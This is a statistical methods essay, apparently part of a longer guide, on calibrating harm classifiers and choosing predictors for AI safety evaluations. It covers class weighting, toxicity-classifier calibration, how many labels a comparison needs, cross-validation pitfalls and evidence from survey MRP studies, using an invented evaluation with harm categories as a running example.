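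Penalties break the match. To stop the terms from becoming extreme, an analyst may add λu²/2 to the total loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fitting equation becomes

sum of p = number of harmful items − λu.

The penalty pulls each category's u toward zero, so the fitted rate is too high for a category below the baseline and too low for one above it. Suppose the baseline is fixed at the invented evaluation's overall rate of 6.85%, λ is 1 and there is no x. If one of 100 labelled weapons responses is harmful, the fitted rate is 2.2% instead of 1%. If five of 500 are harmful, it is 1.3%, because the penalty matters less when there are more labels. This is a form of partial pooling, and the bias may be worth accepting when labels are few. But some common software applies a penalty by default, so an analyst can introduce the bias unintentionally.

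### Class weights and resampling

Developers often give harmful items extra weight in training because harm is rare. If each harmful item counts w times, the average loss is lowest not at t but at

q = wt / (wt + 1 − t).

With w = 10, a rate of 2% becomes 0.2 / 1.18, or about 17%. The other rates in the invented evaluation, 10%, 5% and 1%, become about 53%, 34% and 9%. The formula holds for any proper loss, because the weighting has the same effect as changing the share of harmful items in the data. Discarding nine out of ten harmless items has the same effect.

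Weighting multiplies the odds by w, so dividing them by w reverses it:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

The evaluator has to apply this formula to each score before averaging. Suppose 100 of the 1,500 self-harm responses each have a 20% chance of being harmful and the other 1,400 each have a chance of about 0.7%, so the average is 2%. After tenfold weighting, the average score is 11%. Correcting the individual scores restores the 2%, but applying the formula to the 11% gives only 1.2%.

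Most of the evidence about these methods comes from medical prediction. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples of the rare class. It cites van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that SMOTE and two simpler ways of balancing the data made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare outcome without improving AUC. Balancing improved the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, but only as much as moving the threshold did. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collects reports a calibration measure, so they could not have detected these overestimates.

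The correction formula is exact only when the model responds to weighting as the theory assumes. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested models built from many decision trees on five datasets. A correction of this kind worked after common items were removed but not after SMOTE, which adds artificial examples of the rare class and so changes what that class looks like as well as how common it is. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that even when common items were removed, the corrected average prediction of a random forest varied with the sampling rate and with a setting that controls how each tree splits the data. An evaluator using such a model could therefore change the estimated harm rate just by adjusting that setting.

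Another option is to learn the correction from labels. Platt scaling does this by fitting a logistic regression that converts the model's scores into probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that Platt scaling may be suitable for a model trained with common items removed only if it would also have calibrated the same model trained on all the data.

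### A test with toxicity classifiers

*Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) covers toxicity in online comments, a task much closer to harm detection. About 8% of the comments were toxic. Surana fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 160,000 comments in three different ways and tested each version on another 20,000. Surana then compared the three versions on comments that mention any of eight identity groups and on "background" comments that mention none.

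Each group of comments combined an identity with a label, so toxic and harmless comments about the same identity were in separate groups. Ordinary training minimized the average log loss. Reweighted training gave each comment a weight of N / (G·n), capped at 50, where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n the size of the comment's group. Group DRO repeatedly increased the weight of the groups with the highest loss.

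Surana measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, Surana sorted comments into 15 bins by score, found the absolute gap between the average score and the toxic share in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each by the number of comments in its bin. The last three columns below show how far a group's ECE exceeds the background figure.

| Training | AUC | ECE, all comments | ECE, background | White: excess | Black: excess | Jewish: excess |
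|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.940 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.134 |
| Reweighted | 0.926 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.232 | 0.230 | 0.160 |
| Group DRO | 0.928 | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.017 | 0.027 | 0.011 |

Reweighting made the model better at ranking comments across groups. The chance that a toxic background comment scored higher than a harmless comment mentioning white people rose from 0.78 to 0.88, and the same measure improved for all eight groups. But excess calibration error also grew for all eight. Group DRO nearly removed the differences between groups, but it did so by making calibration poor for every group.

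The error in an estimated rate, which is the gap between the average score and the share of comments that are toxic, cannot exceed the ECE. It may be much smaller, because bins with scores that are too high can offset bins with scores that are too low. For comments mentioning white people, the ECE is 8.7 percentage points after ordinary training and about 26 after reweighting. Surana does not report the signed errors that would show how wrong the group rates were.

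Some of the excess probably comes from small sample sizes. Chance differences between scores and labels raise ECE in small samples, and the identity groups have between 83 and 566 test comments, compared with 18,217 for the background. The group excesses are therefore uncertain, especially the 0.134 for the 83 comments mentioning Jewish people. Sample size is less likely to explain why the excess for white people tripled, since the comments were the same under both training methods and the 95% intervals do not overlap.

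The weight formula would not repair the reweighted model, because dividing all the odds by one number lowers every score, and reweighting had moved some scores down and others up. Among harmless comments mentioning white people, the average score fell from 0.214 to 0.129, but the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%. Surana also tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds value by one constant. The best constant for all three models was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged. Temperature scaling moves scores towards or away from 0.5, so it cannot raise or lower them all together.

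Surana considers reweighting more defensible than Group DRO in practice. For estimating rates, though, the ordinary model is the best starting point of the three, because it had the lowest overall ECE and a smaller ECE than the reweighted model in every group. The study used one small model and identity groups, so we don't know whether reweighting would affect harm categories to the same extent.

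### Matching the loss to the use

Log loss and squared loss are both reasonable for training a predictor or comparing item scores, though squared loss is less sensitive to a few extreme mistakes. If the scores are used to choose which responses people read, the threshold should depend on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a 10% threshold for advanced cancer surgery, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. A threshold chosen this way can suit the decision but still give a badly wrong harm rate if someone estimates that rate by counting flagged responses.

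For published rates, the evaluator should measure the error in the rate itself. Differences in percentage points suit a forecast of how many harmful responses a system will produce, because an error of one point means 10,000 responses per million whatever the true rate. Squared error is then a natural choice if large mistakes are disproportionately costly. But for rare and severe harms, a doubling can matter more than a percentage point, and the usual losses give it little weight:

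| True rate | Estimate | Squared error | Extra log loss | Squared log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.037 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.0001 | 0.0031 | 0.48 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.000001 | 0.00031 | 0.48 |

The squared log ratio, (ln(q / t))², gives the same penalty to any estimate that is double or half the true rate. Log loss falls between squared error and the squared log ratio. As the true rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the penalty for an estimate twice the true rate shrinks by a factor of about 120 under log loss and 10,000 under squared error. An evaluator who adds up squared errors over all categories could therefore choose a predictor that is slightly better on harassment but several times too high on weapons assistance.

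A simpler relative measure is the ratio of observed to expected events, which is the number of harmful items divided by the sum of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues include it among their calibration measures. For predictor P on self-harm advice, the ratio is 30 / 65, or 0.46, so there are fewer than half as many harmful responses as P's scores imply. Relative measures fail when a category has no harmful items, and the log ratio also fails when the estimate is zero. In those cases the evaluator has to use the difference in percentage points.

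## How many labels it takes to tell two predictors apart

The losses in the last section were expected values, which an evaluator could know exactly only with unlimited labels. In practice, evaluators label a few hundred or a few thousand items, so part of the difference between two predictors' average losses is due to chance. If the predictors imply similar category rates, chance can account for the whole difference.

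### How cross-validation works

Testing a model on the same labels used to fit it usually gives a loss that is too low, because the model has adapted to those labels. Cross-validation is a family of techniques that avoid this by fitting a model to part of the data and using the fit to predict the rest (Vehtari, 2020, *Cross-validation FAQ*).

In the common K-fold version, the evaluator randomly divides the labelled items into K equal groups, called folds. With K = 10, the evaluator fits the model to nine folds and scores the items in the tenth, and does this ten times so that each fold is left out once. Every item then has a score from a model fitted without its label, and the average loss over all items is the cross-validated loss.

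A ready-made judge needs none of this. The evaluator doesn't fit it to the labels, so its average loss on a random labelled sample is a fair estimate. With either kind of predictor, the evaluator still has to check whether the gap between two average losses is larger than chance would produce.

### Why a better rate barely lowers the average loss

Wang and Gelman ran into this problem in opinion polling. Their 2014 paper, *Difficulty of selecting among multilevel models using predictive accuracy*, used 71 outcomes from the US Cooperative Congressional Election Survey. For each outcome, they fitted logistic regressions that predicted a person's answer from income and state, with three degrees of pooling. Complete pooling ignores differences between states, no pooling estimates each state from its own respondents alone, and partial pooling falls between the two.

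In the blog post *3 reasons why you can’t always use predictive performance to choose among models*, Gelman reports that partial pooling had the lowest cross-validated log loss, as he expected, but that its lead over complete pooling was surprisingly small. No pooling did far worse because its predictions were noisy in states with few respondents. Gelman calls partial pooling "evidently superior", but he does not check its estimates against known state averages in the post. He is confident because states differ, so a model that ignores the differences must get some states wrong.

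The invented evaluation, where the true rates are known, has the same pattern. Complete pooling would give every response the overall rate of 6.85%, for an expected log loss of 0.250. Giving each response its category's true rate would lower the loss by only 4%, to 0.240. Yet the pooled estimate for weapons assistance is nearly seven times the true rate.

Wang and Gelman explain the small gap with a single cell of a survey, meaning one combination of characteristics such as a state and an income band. The true share in the cell is 40%, and three models estimate it as 41%, 44% and 38%. Recomputing the expected log losses gives:

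| Estimate | Expected log loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (the true share) | 0.6730 | 0 |
| 41% | 0.6732 | 0.0002 |
| 38% | 0.6739 | 0.0008 |
| 44% | 0.6763 | 0.0033 |

The blog post swaps the last two losses, giving 0.6739 for 44% and 0.6763 for 38%. That must be a mistake, since 44% is twice as far from the truth as 38%. The lecture slides *Anti-Abortion Democrats, Jimmy Carter Republicans, and the Missing Leap Day Babies* (Gelman, 2015) have them in the right order.

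Almost all of the loss is entropy, which no estimate can reduce. Replacing the 44% estimate with 41% removes three quarters of the error in the rate but less than half a percent of the loss. The difference can still matter a lot. Gelman points out that the same three figures were Mitt Romney's shares of the two-party vote in Massachusetts (38%), New Jersey (41%) and Oregon (44%) in the 2012 presidential election.

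A reader of the post suggested using the loss only to rank models, without interpreting the size of the gaps between them. Gelman replied that the measure can be too noisy or biased even for that.

### From 13,000 labels to 1,500

Wang and Gelman wrote that nobody would notice such small differences in cross-validation unless the cell were huge. In *Survey Statistics*, Shira Mitchell (March 2026) estimated that it would take about 13,000 observations in the cell to distinguish the best model from the worst.

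Her calculation starts with the model that estimates 41%. Its log loss is −ln 0.41 = 0.892 for a person who is in the 40% and −ln 0.59 = 0.528 for anyone else. The variance of that loss is

0.4 × 0.6 × (0.892 − 0.528)² = 0.0318,

so the standard error of the average loss over n people is √(0.0318 / n). Mitchell asks for a standard error of half the difference between the models, or 0.0031 / 2, and solving for n gives about 13,000.

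That standard error applies to one model's average loss, but the evaluator needs the standard error of the difference between two models' average losses. When both models score the same items, their losses rise and fall together, so much of the noise cancels in the difference. *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard method, which is to subtract one model's loss from the other's on each item and calculate the standard error from those differences.

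Let d be the loss of the 44% estimate minus the loss of the 41% estimate. Its value is −0.0706 for a person in the 40%, for whom the higher estimate does better, and +0.0522 for anyone else. Then

mean of d = 0.4 × (−0.0706) + 0.6 × 0.0522 = 0.0031

variance of d = 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.0706 + 0.0522)² = 0.0036.

The variance is about a ninth of the figure Mitchell used. The mean equals two standard errors when n = 4 × variance / mean², which is about 1,540 with unrounded values. If the evaluator instead tested each model on a separate sample, the variances would add and each sample would need about 19,500 labels, so 13,000 is not the right number for either design.

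With 1,540 labels, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time. The evaluator would need about 3,000 labels to raise that chance to 80%.

Some pairs of estimates are much harder to separate. Distinguishing 41% from 38% takes about 37,000 labels on the same calculation, although these estimates are just as far apart as 41% and 44%. Squared loss shows why. For two fixed estimates a and b with midpoint m, the difference in loss on one item is (b − a)(a + b − 2y), which has mean 2(b − a)(m − t) and standard deviation 2(b − a)√(t(1 − t)) when b is the larger estimate. The distance b − a cancels, leaving

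n = 4t(1 − t) / (m − t)².

The number of labels needed depends on how far the midpoint between the two predictions is from the true rate. If the true rate is 40%, the midpoint of 41% and 44% is 2.5 points away, while the midpoint of 41% and 38% is half a point away. The distance matters because the evaluator is in effect checking whether the share of positive labels falls above or below the midpoint. Log loss works in nearly the same way, with a slightly different dividing line.

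As Gelman (2016) argues in *evaluating models with predictive accuracy*, a much better model may barely stand out in cross-validation, even with a large data set. But a tiny gap in average loss can sometimes be detected. In the invented evaluation, about 630 labels drawn at random from all 10,000 responses would be enough for the 0.010 gap between complete pooling and the exact rates to equal two standard errors.

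### A true rate of 2%

Harm rates are usually much lower than 40%. Suppose one predictor gives every self-harm response the true rate of 2% and another gives every response 4%. The midpoint is 3%, so squared loss requires

n = 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² = 784 labels.

Under log loss, d is −0.693 for a harmful response and +0.0206 for a harmless one. The mean of d is 0.0063 and its variance is 0.0100, so it takes about 990 labels to tell the two predictors apart.

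| True rate | Estimates | Loss | Mean difference | Standard deviation | Labels for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41% and 44% | Log | 0.0031 | 0.060 | 1,540 |
| 40% | 41% and 38% | Log | 0.0006 | 0.062 | 37,000 |
| 2% | 2% and 4% | Squared | 0.0004 | 0.0056 | 780 |
| 2% | 2% and 4% | Log | 0.0063 | 0.100 | 990 |

On average, only 16 to 20 of these labelled responses would be harmful, and the result depends almost entirely on that count. With 784 labels and squared loss, the evaluator would wrongly prefer the 4% estimate after finding 24 harmful responses instead of the expected 16. Chance alone would produce 24 or more about 3% of the time. The count would also reach 24 if people wrongly marked eight of the 768 harmless responses as harmful, an error rate of about 1%.

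Telling the true rate from double that rate takes about 16 harmful items under squared loss and about 20 under log loss, and these numbers hardly change as harm becomes rarer. The number of labels needed to find that many harmful items therefore grows in inverse proportion to the true rate. At a rate of 0.1%, it is about 16,000 under squared loss.

The labels also have to come from the category in question. Self-harm advice makes up 15% of the invented evaluation, so an evaluator who sampled from all the responses would need about 5,200 labels to get 784 from that category. If the evaluator wants only the rate among these 1,500 responses, and not the rate in a larger set they represent, sampling without replacement reduces the requirement to between 500 and 600 labels.

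### When the evaluator also has to fit the model

All these calculations assume that the estimates are fixed before anyone looks at the labels. That is realistic for a ready-made judge, but a model that the evaluator fits by cross-validation changes slightly from fold to fold. Mitchell notes that her estimate leaves out this variation. The corrected figure of 1,540 also leaves it out.

Refitting makes the losses on different items depend on one another. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, explain that each item is used for both training and testing, so n cross-validated losses contain less information than n independent ones. The usual standard error, which is the standard deviation of the losses divided by √n, does not account for this dependence.

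Bates and colleagues show how large the effect can be with a simulated yes-or-no outcome. They fitted a penalized logistic regression to data sets with 90 observations and 1,000 variables, only four of which affected the outcome. Intervals meant to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual method understated the variance by a factor of about 2.65, so the intervals should have been about 1.6 times as wide. If the same factor applied to the paired comparison of 41% and 44%, the requirement would rise from 1,540 labels to about 4,100. That is only an illustration, because few harm evaluations have so many variables and so few observations, and the factor is for one model's error rather than the difference between two. Bates and colleagues cite work showing that comparing two models is in some sense easier than estimating the error of either.

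Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that a single run of cross-validation cannot give an unbiased estimate of its own variance. Bates and colleagues therefore propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the whole procedure inside many subsets of the data and measures how far its error estimates are from the errors on held-out items. In their experiments, this usually brought the coverage of the confidence intervals close to the intended level. Nested cross-validation requires many more model fits, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) notes that Bates and colleagues also suggest repeating the entire nested procedure and averaging the results.

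Bates and colleagues also prove that, for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to many similar data sets better than it estimates the error of the one model the evaluator has. An evaluator who wants to know that model's error can test it on labels never used in fitting.

Sivula and colleagues studied comparisons directly by simulating thousands of data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations and comparing two linear regressions, one of which had an extra variable. When that variable had little or no effect, the two models made similar predictions, and the standard error of the difference was usually too small. The errors in the estimated difference were also strongly skewed, so the usual normal approximation was poor. If the variable had no effect, the skew remained however large the data set was. They found similar behaviour in several other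 types of model and with ten-fold cross-validation. Their simulations used continuous outcomes and counts, so applying the results to harm labels is an inference.

When two models make similar predictions, choosing the wrong one is unlikely to increase average loss much, but it can greatly change the estimated harm rate for a category. The 2% and 4% estimates differ by only 0.0063 in log loss per item, yet choosing the wrong one changes the published harm rate by a factor of two.

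The same caution applies to a rule of thumb from Vehtari, one of the researchers on that study. He adds up the differences in log score over all the items and treats a total below 4 as small. With 500 self-harm labels, the expected total for the 2% and 4% estimates is 3.2, so they would count as nearly equivalent under this rule. Vehtari recommends using a measure specific to the application where one exists.

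### When a comparison is too noisy to use

Vehtari considers the standard error fairly reliable when the total difference is above 4, there are more than 100 observations and the model is not badly wrong. For harm categories, the earlier arithmetic suggests adding a minimum number of harmful items. A workable rule is to treat two predictors as undecided in a category unless

- both have scored the same labelled items, with at least 100 labels and about 20 harmful items in the category, and
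- the average difference in loss is more than two standard errors, calculated from the item-by-item differences.

If the evaluator fitted either predictor by ordinary cross-validation, a margin of about three standard errors is safer, because the simulation by Bates and colleagues found that the standard error was understated 1.6-fold. If the items include several responses to the same prompt, the evaluator should average the differences within each prompt before calculating the standard error, because such responses tend to be alike. If the evaluator compares many predictors, the one with the lowest loss may have come first by luck, which a fresh set of labels can check.

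An "undecided" result does not mean that the predictors are equally good. An evaluator can often predict this result before labelling anything by putting two rates whose difference would matter into the midpoint formula. For weapons assistance, telling the true rate of 1% from 2% would take about 1,580 labels from a large population, or about 380 of the 500 responses in the invented evaluation. An evaluator willing to label 380 responses could label the other 120 too and count the harmful ones directly.

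A comparison that passes the rule shows only which predictor has the lower item-level error. On 1,000 self-harm labels, predictor P from the earlier example would have lower squared loss than predictor Q by more than four standard errors, even though P's estimated rate is more than twice the true rate.

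## Choosing a predictor by its error on category rates

An evaluator who wants accurate category rates can compare predictors by calculating the harm rate each one gives for a category and measuring how far it is from the rate in a human-labelled sample.

### The procedure

1. **Fix the categories and their weights.** The evaluator decides which rates to publish, and how much an error in each one matters, before seeing any results.
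2. **List the candidates.** They can include ready-made classifiers, judges with different instructions or thresholds, and fitted statistical models. Averaging a classifier's scores and counting its flags make two separate candidates. A crude baseline is also worth including.
3. **Hold out labelled items.** People label a random sample from each category, and nobody uses those labels to fit or adjust a candidate.
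4. **Compute each candidate's rate in each category.**
5. **Compare it with the labelled rate.** The candidate's score for the category is the squared gap between the two.
6. **Combine the scores across categories**, using the weights from step 1.
7. **Check whether the differences between candidates exceed the noise** that comes from labelling only a sample.

The choice of weights can determine which predictor scores best. The next table compares three candidates in the invented evaluation: predictor P from the earlier sections, a new predictor R, and a baseline that predicts the overall rate of 6.85% for every response. The typical category error is the square root of the average squared error. The last three rows are in percentage points.

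| | True rate | P | R | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 10% | 9.70% | 7.0% | 6.85% |
| Fraud | 5% | 6.35% | 5.2% | 6.85% |
| Self-harm advice | 2% | 4.34% | 2.2% | 6.85% |
| Weapons assistance | 1% | 3.67% | 1.1% | 6.85% |
| Error in the overall rate | | +0.7 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Typical category error, equal weights | | 1.9 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Typical category error, weighted by responses | | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

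Each candidate wins on one measure. The baseline gets the overall rate exactly right although all four of its category rates are wrong, because its overestimates in three categories cancel its underestimate for harassment. If w is a category's weight, q the candidate's rate and t the true rate, the two kinds of error are

squared error in the overall rate = (sum of w(q − t))²

average squared error over categories = sum of w(q − t)².

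Errors of opposite sign cancel only in the overall rate, so an evaluator who publishes a table of categories needs the average over categories.

R has the lower category error when all categories have equal weight, because P's estimates are more than double the true rates in the two rarest categories. P has the lower error when categories are weighted by their number of responses, because R's estimate is three points too low for harassment, which accounts for half the responses. Equal weights suit a report in which errors on weapons assistance matter as much as errors on harassment.

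### Correcting for noise in the labelled rate

In practice the evaluator does not know t and has to use m, the rate among n labelled items. The labelled rate equals t plus a sampling error, which averages zero and has variance t(1 − t)/n. If the candidate's rate q does not depend on these labels, then

expected value of (q − m)² = (q − t)² + t(1 − t)/n.

The squared gap therefore overstates the true squared error by t(1 − t)/n on average. With 300 labels and a true rate of 2%, a perfect candidate would typically appear wrong by about 0.8 percentage points.

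The evaluator can estimate the excess from the labels and subtract it:

corrected score = (q − m)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

The divisor is n − 1 because m(1 − m) is slightly smaller than t(1 − t) on average. With this divisor, the corrected score averages exactly (q − t)² over repeated samples. If the evaluator wants the rate among only the category's N items, they multiply the subtracted term by 1 − n/N.

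Suppose that people label 300 self-harm responses from a large supply and find 7 harmful ones, a rate of 2.33%. These are the scores in squared percentage points:

| | P | R |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gap to the labelled rate | 4.03 | 0.02 |
| Noise correction | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| Corrected score | 3.26 | −0.74 |
| True squared error | 5.48 | 0.04 |

The correction depends only on the labels, so it is the same for both candidates and cannot change their ranking. P's score is 4.01 higher than R's both before and after the correction is subtracted. An evaluator who only wants to choose between the candidates can skip the correction, but it matters for judging how large an error is or for comparing categories with different numbers of labels.

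R's corrected score is negative because its gap happens to be smaller than chance alone would usually produce. The evaluator should keep negative values when averaging over categories, since replacing them with zeros would raise the average.

The correction removes the average effect of the noise, but chance can still put the wrong candidate first. For two candidates with rates q₁ and q₂, the difference between their scores in a category has a standard error of

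2 × |q₁ − q₂| × √(t(1 − t)/n).

To get the standard error of the combined difference, the evaluator multiplies each category's standard error by its weight, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root. With 300 labels in each category and equal weights, the expected difference between P and R is 1.4 squared points and its standard error is 2.7. That comparison is undecided. The baseline's expected score is worse than P's by 14 with a standard error of 2.8, so the same labels are easily enough to reject it. (The previous section covers the number of labels needed for a comparison.)

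An evaluator can often reduce the noise by averaging the candidate's scores over only the labelled items instead of the whole category. The gap is then the average of f − y, the score minus the label, and its variance is Var(f − y)/n. A sample with unusually many harmful responses raises P's average as well as the labelled rate, so much of the sampling error cancels. For P on self-harm advice, this lowers the standard error of the gap from 0.81 points to 0.27. But the noise correction is now the sample variance of f − y divided by n, which differs between candidates and can change their ranking, so the evaluator has to apply it.

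### Labels that a candidate has already used

All of this assumes that the candidate's rate does not depend on the labels used to score it. If an analyst fits a model to those same labels, its rate q rises and falls with m, and the expected squared gap shrinks by twice their covariance. In the extreme case, an unpenalized logistic regression with a term for each category reproduces the labelled rates exactly, so its gap would be zero no matter how few labels it had.

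Cross-validation solves this problem only if the evaluator squares the gaps before averaging them over the folds. Suppose a category has 200 labels in two folds of 100, with one harmful item in the first fold and three in the second. A candidate that copies the rate in its training data predicts 3% for the first fold, where the labelled rate is 1%, and 1% for the second, where it is 3%. The gaps are +2 and −2 points, which average to zero, so the candidate looks perfect. This always happens with equal folds, because the copied rates average to the overall labelled rate.

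Squaring each gap first gives 4 squared points per fold. Subtracting the noise corrections of 1.0 and 2.9 leaves an average of about 2.0. This is close to the correct value of 1.96, the expected squared error of a rate copied from 100 labels when the true rate is 2%. A separate held-out sample avoids the problem altogether.

### Evidence from survey simulations

Survey researchers face the same choice of predictor when they use multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), a method for estimating opinion in a population from an unrepresentative sample. They fit a model to the sample and predict the outcome for each combination of characteristics (a cell), then average the predictions, weighting each cell by the number of people in the population who belong to it. Harm evaluators do much the same thing when they predict the probability of harm for every response and average the predictions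 within categories.

Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Using leave-one-out cross-validation (LOO) in a multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) workflow*, tested whether scores for individual predictions can identify the best model for population estimates. They simulated 100 populations of 10,000 people with a yes-or-no outcome and drew a sample of 1,000 from each. Four variables described each person:

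| | Weak effect on the outcome | Strong effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak effect on being sampled** | "Ignorable" | "Precision" |
| **Strong effect on being sampled** | "Inconsequential" | "Bias" |

The researchers fitted 15 models, one for every combination of these variables. They scored each model by leave-one-out cross-validation, which measures how well a model predicts each person's answer when fitted to everyone else's, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model each time. They then compared these scores with the interval score, which is calculated from the known true value and is better for narrow intervals that contain it.

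The two measures had an absolute correlation of 0.98 for individual predictions within the sample, but only 0.53 for the population estimate. Leave-one-out scores correctly ranked models with both the precision and bias variables first and models with neither last. However, they slightly favoured models with only the precision variable over models with only the bias variable, even though the bias-only models were almost as accurate as the best. Weighting the scores to represent the population raised the correlation to 0.69 but did not correct the ranking.

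Kuh and colleagues confirmed the reason by changing how strongly each variable affected the outcome. Whether they strengthened the effect of the precision variable or the bias variable, the models with only the strengthened variable ranked second by leave-one-out score. The models with the bias variable had better interval scores both times. Leave-one-out scores reflected how well a variable predicted the outcome, but not whether omitting it would distort the average.

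In a safety evaluation, this failure should be most serious when the labelled items are unrepresentative, for example when people label only responses that users reported or a classifier flagged. A random audit sample largely avoids it. The researchers also found that the best model differed from one small area to another, which a random sample would not fix. An evaluator may likewise find that no single predictor is best in every harm category.

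Item-level scores did better in part of a second simulation, in which Kuh and colleagues compared two versions of the same model that differed in how they pooled information between neighbouring groups. For the three smallest groups, with about 18 sampled people each, leave-one-out scores usually ranked the two versions in the same order as the interval score.

Kennedy, Vehtari and Gelman (2024), in *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction*, tested a score for the population estimate. They subtracted the share of positive answers in each cell's sample from the model's prediction for that cell. They then weighted these differences by the number of people in each cell, added them and squared the total, so that errors in different cells could cancel as they do in the final estimate.

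They simulated populations of 20,000 and samples of 1,000 that included at least one person from every cell. They fitted four models: one with all four variables, one without the precision variable, one without the bias variable and one without either. They scored the models with leave-one-cell-out cross-validation, which predicts each cell from a model fitted to all the others. The first simulated data set had 293 cells, with an average of about 3.4 sampled people in each.

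The new score preserved the true order of the models, and in particular separated those with the bias variable from those without it. Averaging the scores of the separate cells gave a very different order. But the new score considerably understated the size of the errors, and leaving cells out of the fitting raised the score only slightly. Kennedy and colleagues therefore recommend it for ranking models but warn against using it to measure the size of the error. They leave the cause of the understatement for further research.

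One possible cause is that the score adds the held-out gaps before squaring them, so they can cancel, as in the two-fold example. Another is that the models and the sample shares may be wrong in the same direction. The researchers divided each variable into five broad groups, so people within one cell still differed in both their chance of being sampled and their chance of a positive answer. This would make the sample shares too high, and a model fitted to the same sample would repeat the error, so comparing the two would not reveal it. For harm rates, the equivalent would be a mistake that the human labellers and the predictor both make.

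Averaging the squared errors cell by cell had the opposite effect, slightly overstating the true average. Noise in the sample shares would cause this.

Kennedy and colleagues also calculated the new score for subpopulations, such as one age group, and averaged it over all the levels of a variable. This average is the closest match to a table of harm categories. It clearly separated good models from bad ones for the two variables with strong effects on the outcome. For the other two, it was noisier but still ranked the models in the same order. Again, the best model depended on which variable defined the subpopulations being estimated.

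The method needs at least one observation in every cell. In another simulation, the samples covered only 29% of cells on average, so the researchers filled the gaps with predictions from a trusted "reference" model. The ranking was right when the reference was the model with all four variables. When the reference was the model without the bias variable, the ranking no longer matched the ranking from cross-validation on the observed cells. An evaluator with no labels for some category could use a stronger judge as the reference, but this would measure agreement with that judge. The evaluator should first check that judge against the labels in categories that have them.

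All these results come from simulations with a similar design, which Kennedy and colleagues call severe and possibly unlike real applications. The results support the general approach of judging a predictor by its error on the quantity that will be published, but they do not show how often this would change the choice of a harm predictor.

### Whether the labelled rate is a good enough standard

In October 2025, Mitchell asked in *Survey Statistics* whether the proposal amounts to judging the MRP estimate against the classical poststratification estimate, which averages the sample shares, weighted by cell size, without a model. The concern is that an analyst could publish this direct estimate if it is good enough to judge the model, and if it is too noisy to publish, it may also be too noisy to judge the model.

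The description is accurate for both the basic version of the score and the procedure above, which compares each candidate with the labelled rate. The comparison can still be useful because an evaluator can combine many noisy comparisons to choose one predictor. Suppose there are 40 categories, each with a true rate of 5% and 50 labels. One candidate is wrong by 1 point in every category, and the other by 3 points in the same direction. The labelled rate in a single category is typically wrong by 3.1 points, so it is a worse estimate than the better candidate's and no better than the other's. Averaged over the 40 categories, however, the candidates' scores differ by 8 squared points, which is more than four times the standard error of about 1.9. The evaluator can therefore identify the better candidate even with too few labels to estimate the rate well in any one category.

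This argument holds only if the labelled items were sampled at random and their labels were not used to build the candidates. If the labelled rates are all biased in the same direction, adding categories will not help, and the comparison will favour candidates with the same bias.

When labels are plentiful, publishing the direct estimate may well be the better choice. The evaluator can check by comparing a candidate's corrected score with m(1 − m)/n, which approximates the squared error of the labelled rate. With 300 labels per category, the expected values in squared percentage points are:

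| Category | Labelled rate | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 3.00 | 0.09 | 9.00 |
| Fraud | 1.58 | 1.82 | 0.04 |
| Self-harm advice | 0.65 | 5.48 | 0.04 |
| Weapons assistance | 0.33 | 7.13 | 0.01 |

If P were the only predictor available, an evaluator would do better to publish the labelled rate in every category except harassment. In practice, the corrected scores are noisy too, so small differences in a table like this should not determine the choice.

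### A field use: union membership

The political scientists Ahlquist and Thai (2026) used this kind of comparison on real data in *How Low Can You Go*. They wanted to estimate union membership for American counties, congressional districts and local labour markets. They cite the two simulation studies as a reason to test models on state averages as well as on individuals.

They trained seven candidate models on 80% of the responses to the Current Population Survey, a large government survey. They measured AUC on the other 20% and compared each model's estimated membership rate for every state with the published rate. The table gives some of their results for 2007, with typical errors in percentage points. The "state only" model uses only the worker's state. A random forest and XGBoost both combine many decision trees.

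| Model | AUC | Error in state rates | Error in private-sector state rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.655 | 0.5 | 5.2 |
| Hierarchical logistic regression | 0.815 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Random forest | 0.826 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| XGBoost | 0.828 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Random forest, also given the state | 0.831 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Ahlquist and Thai chose the hierarchical regression. XGBoost had the highest AUC of the seven candidates, but its error in state rates was twice the regression's. In 2019, XGBoost also had a higher AUC than the regression (0.817 against 0.803) and a larger error (1.7 points against 0.9).

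Part of the difference arises because the regression had a term for each state, while the two tree-based candidates were not given workers' states. When the researchers added state to the random forest, in a version run only for comparison, its error fell from 1.9 points to 1.5 in 2007 and from 2.0 to 1.2 in 2019. A harm predictor that is not given an item's category could have the same disadvantage.

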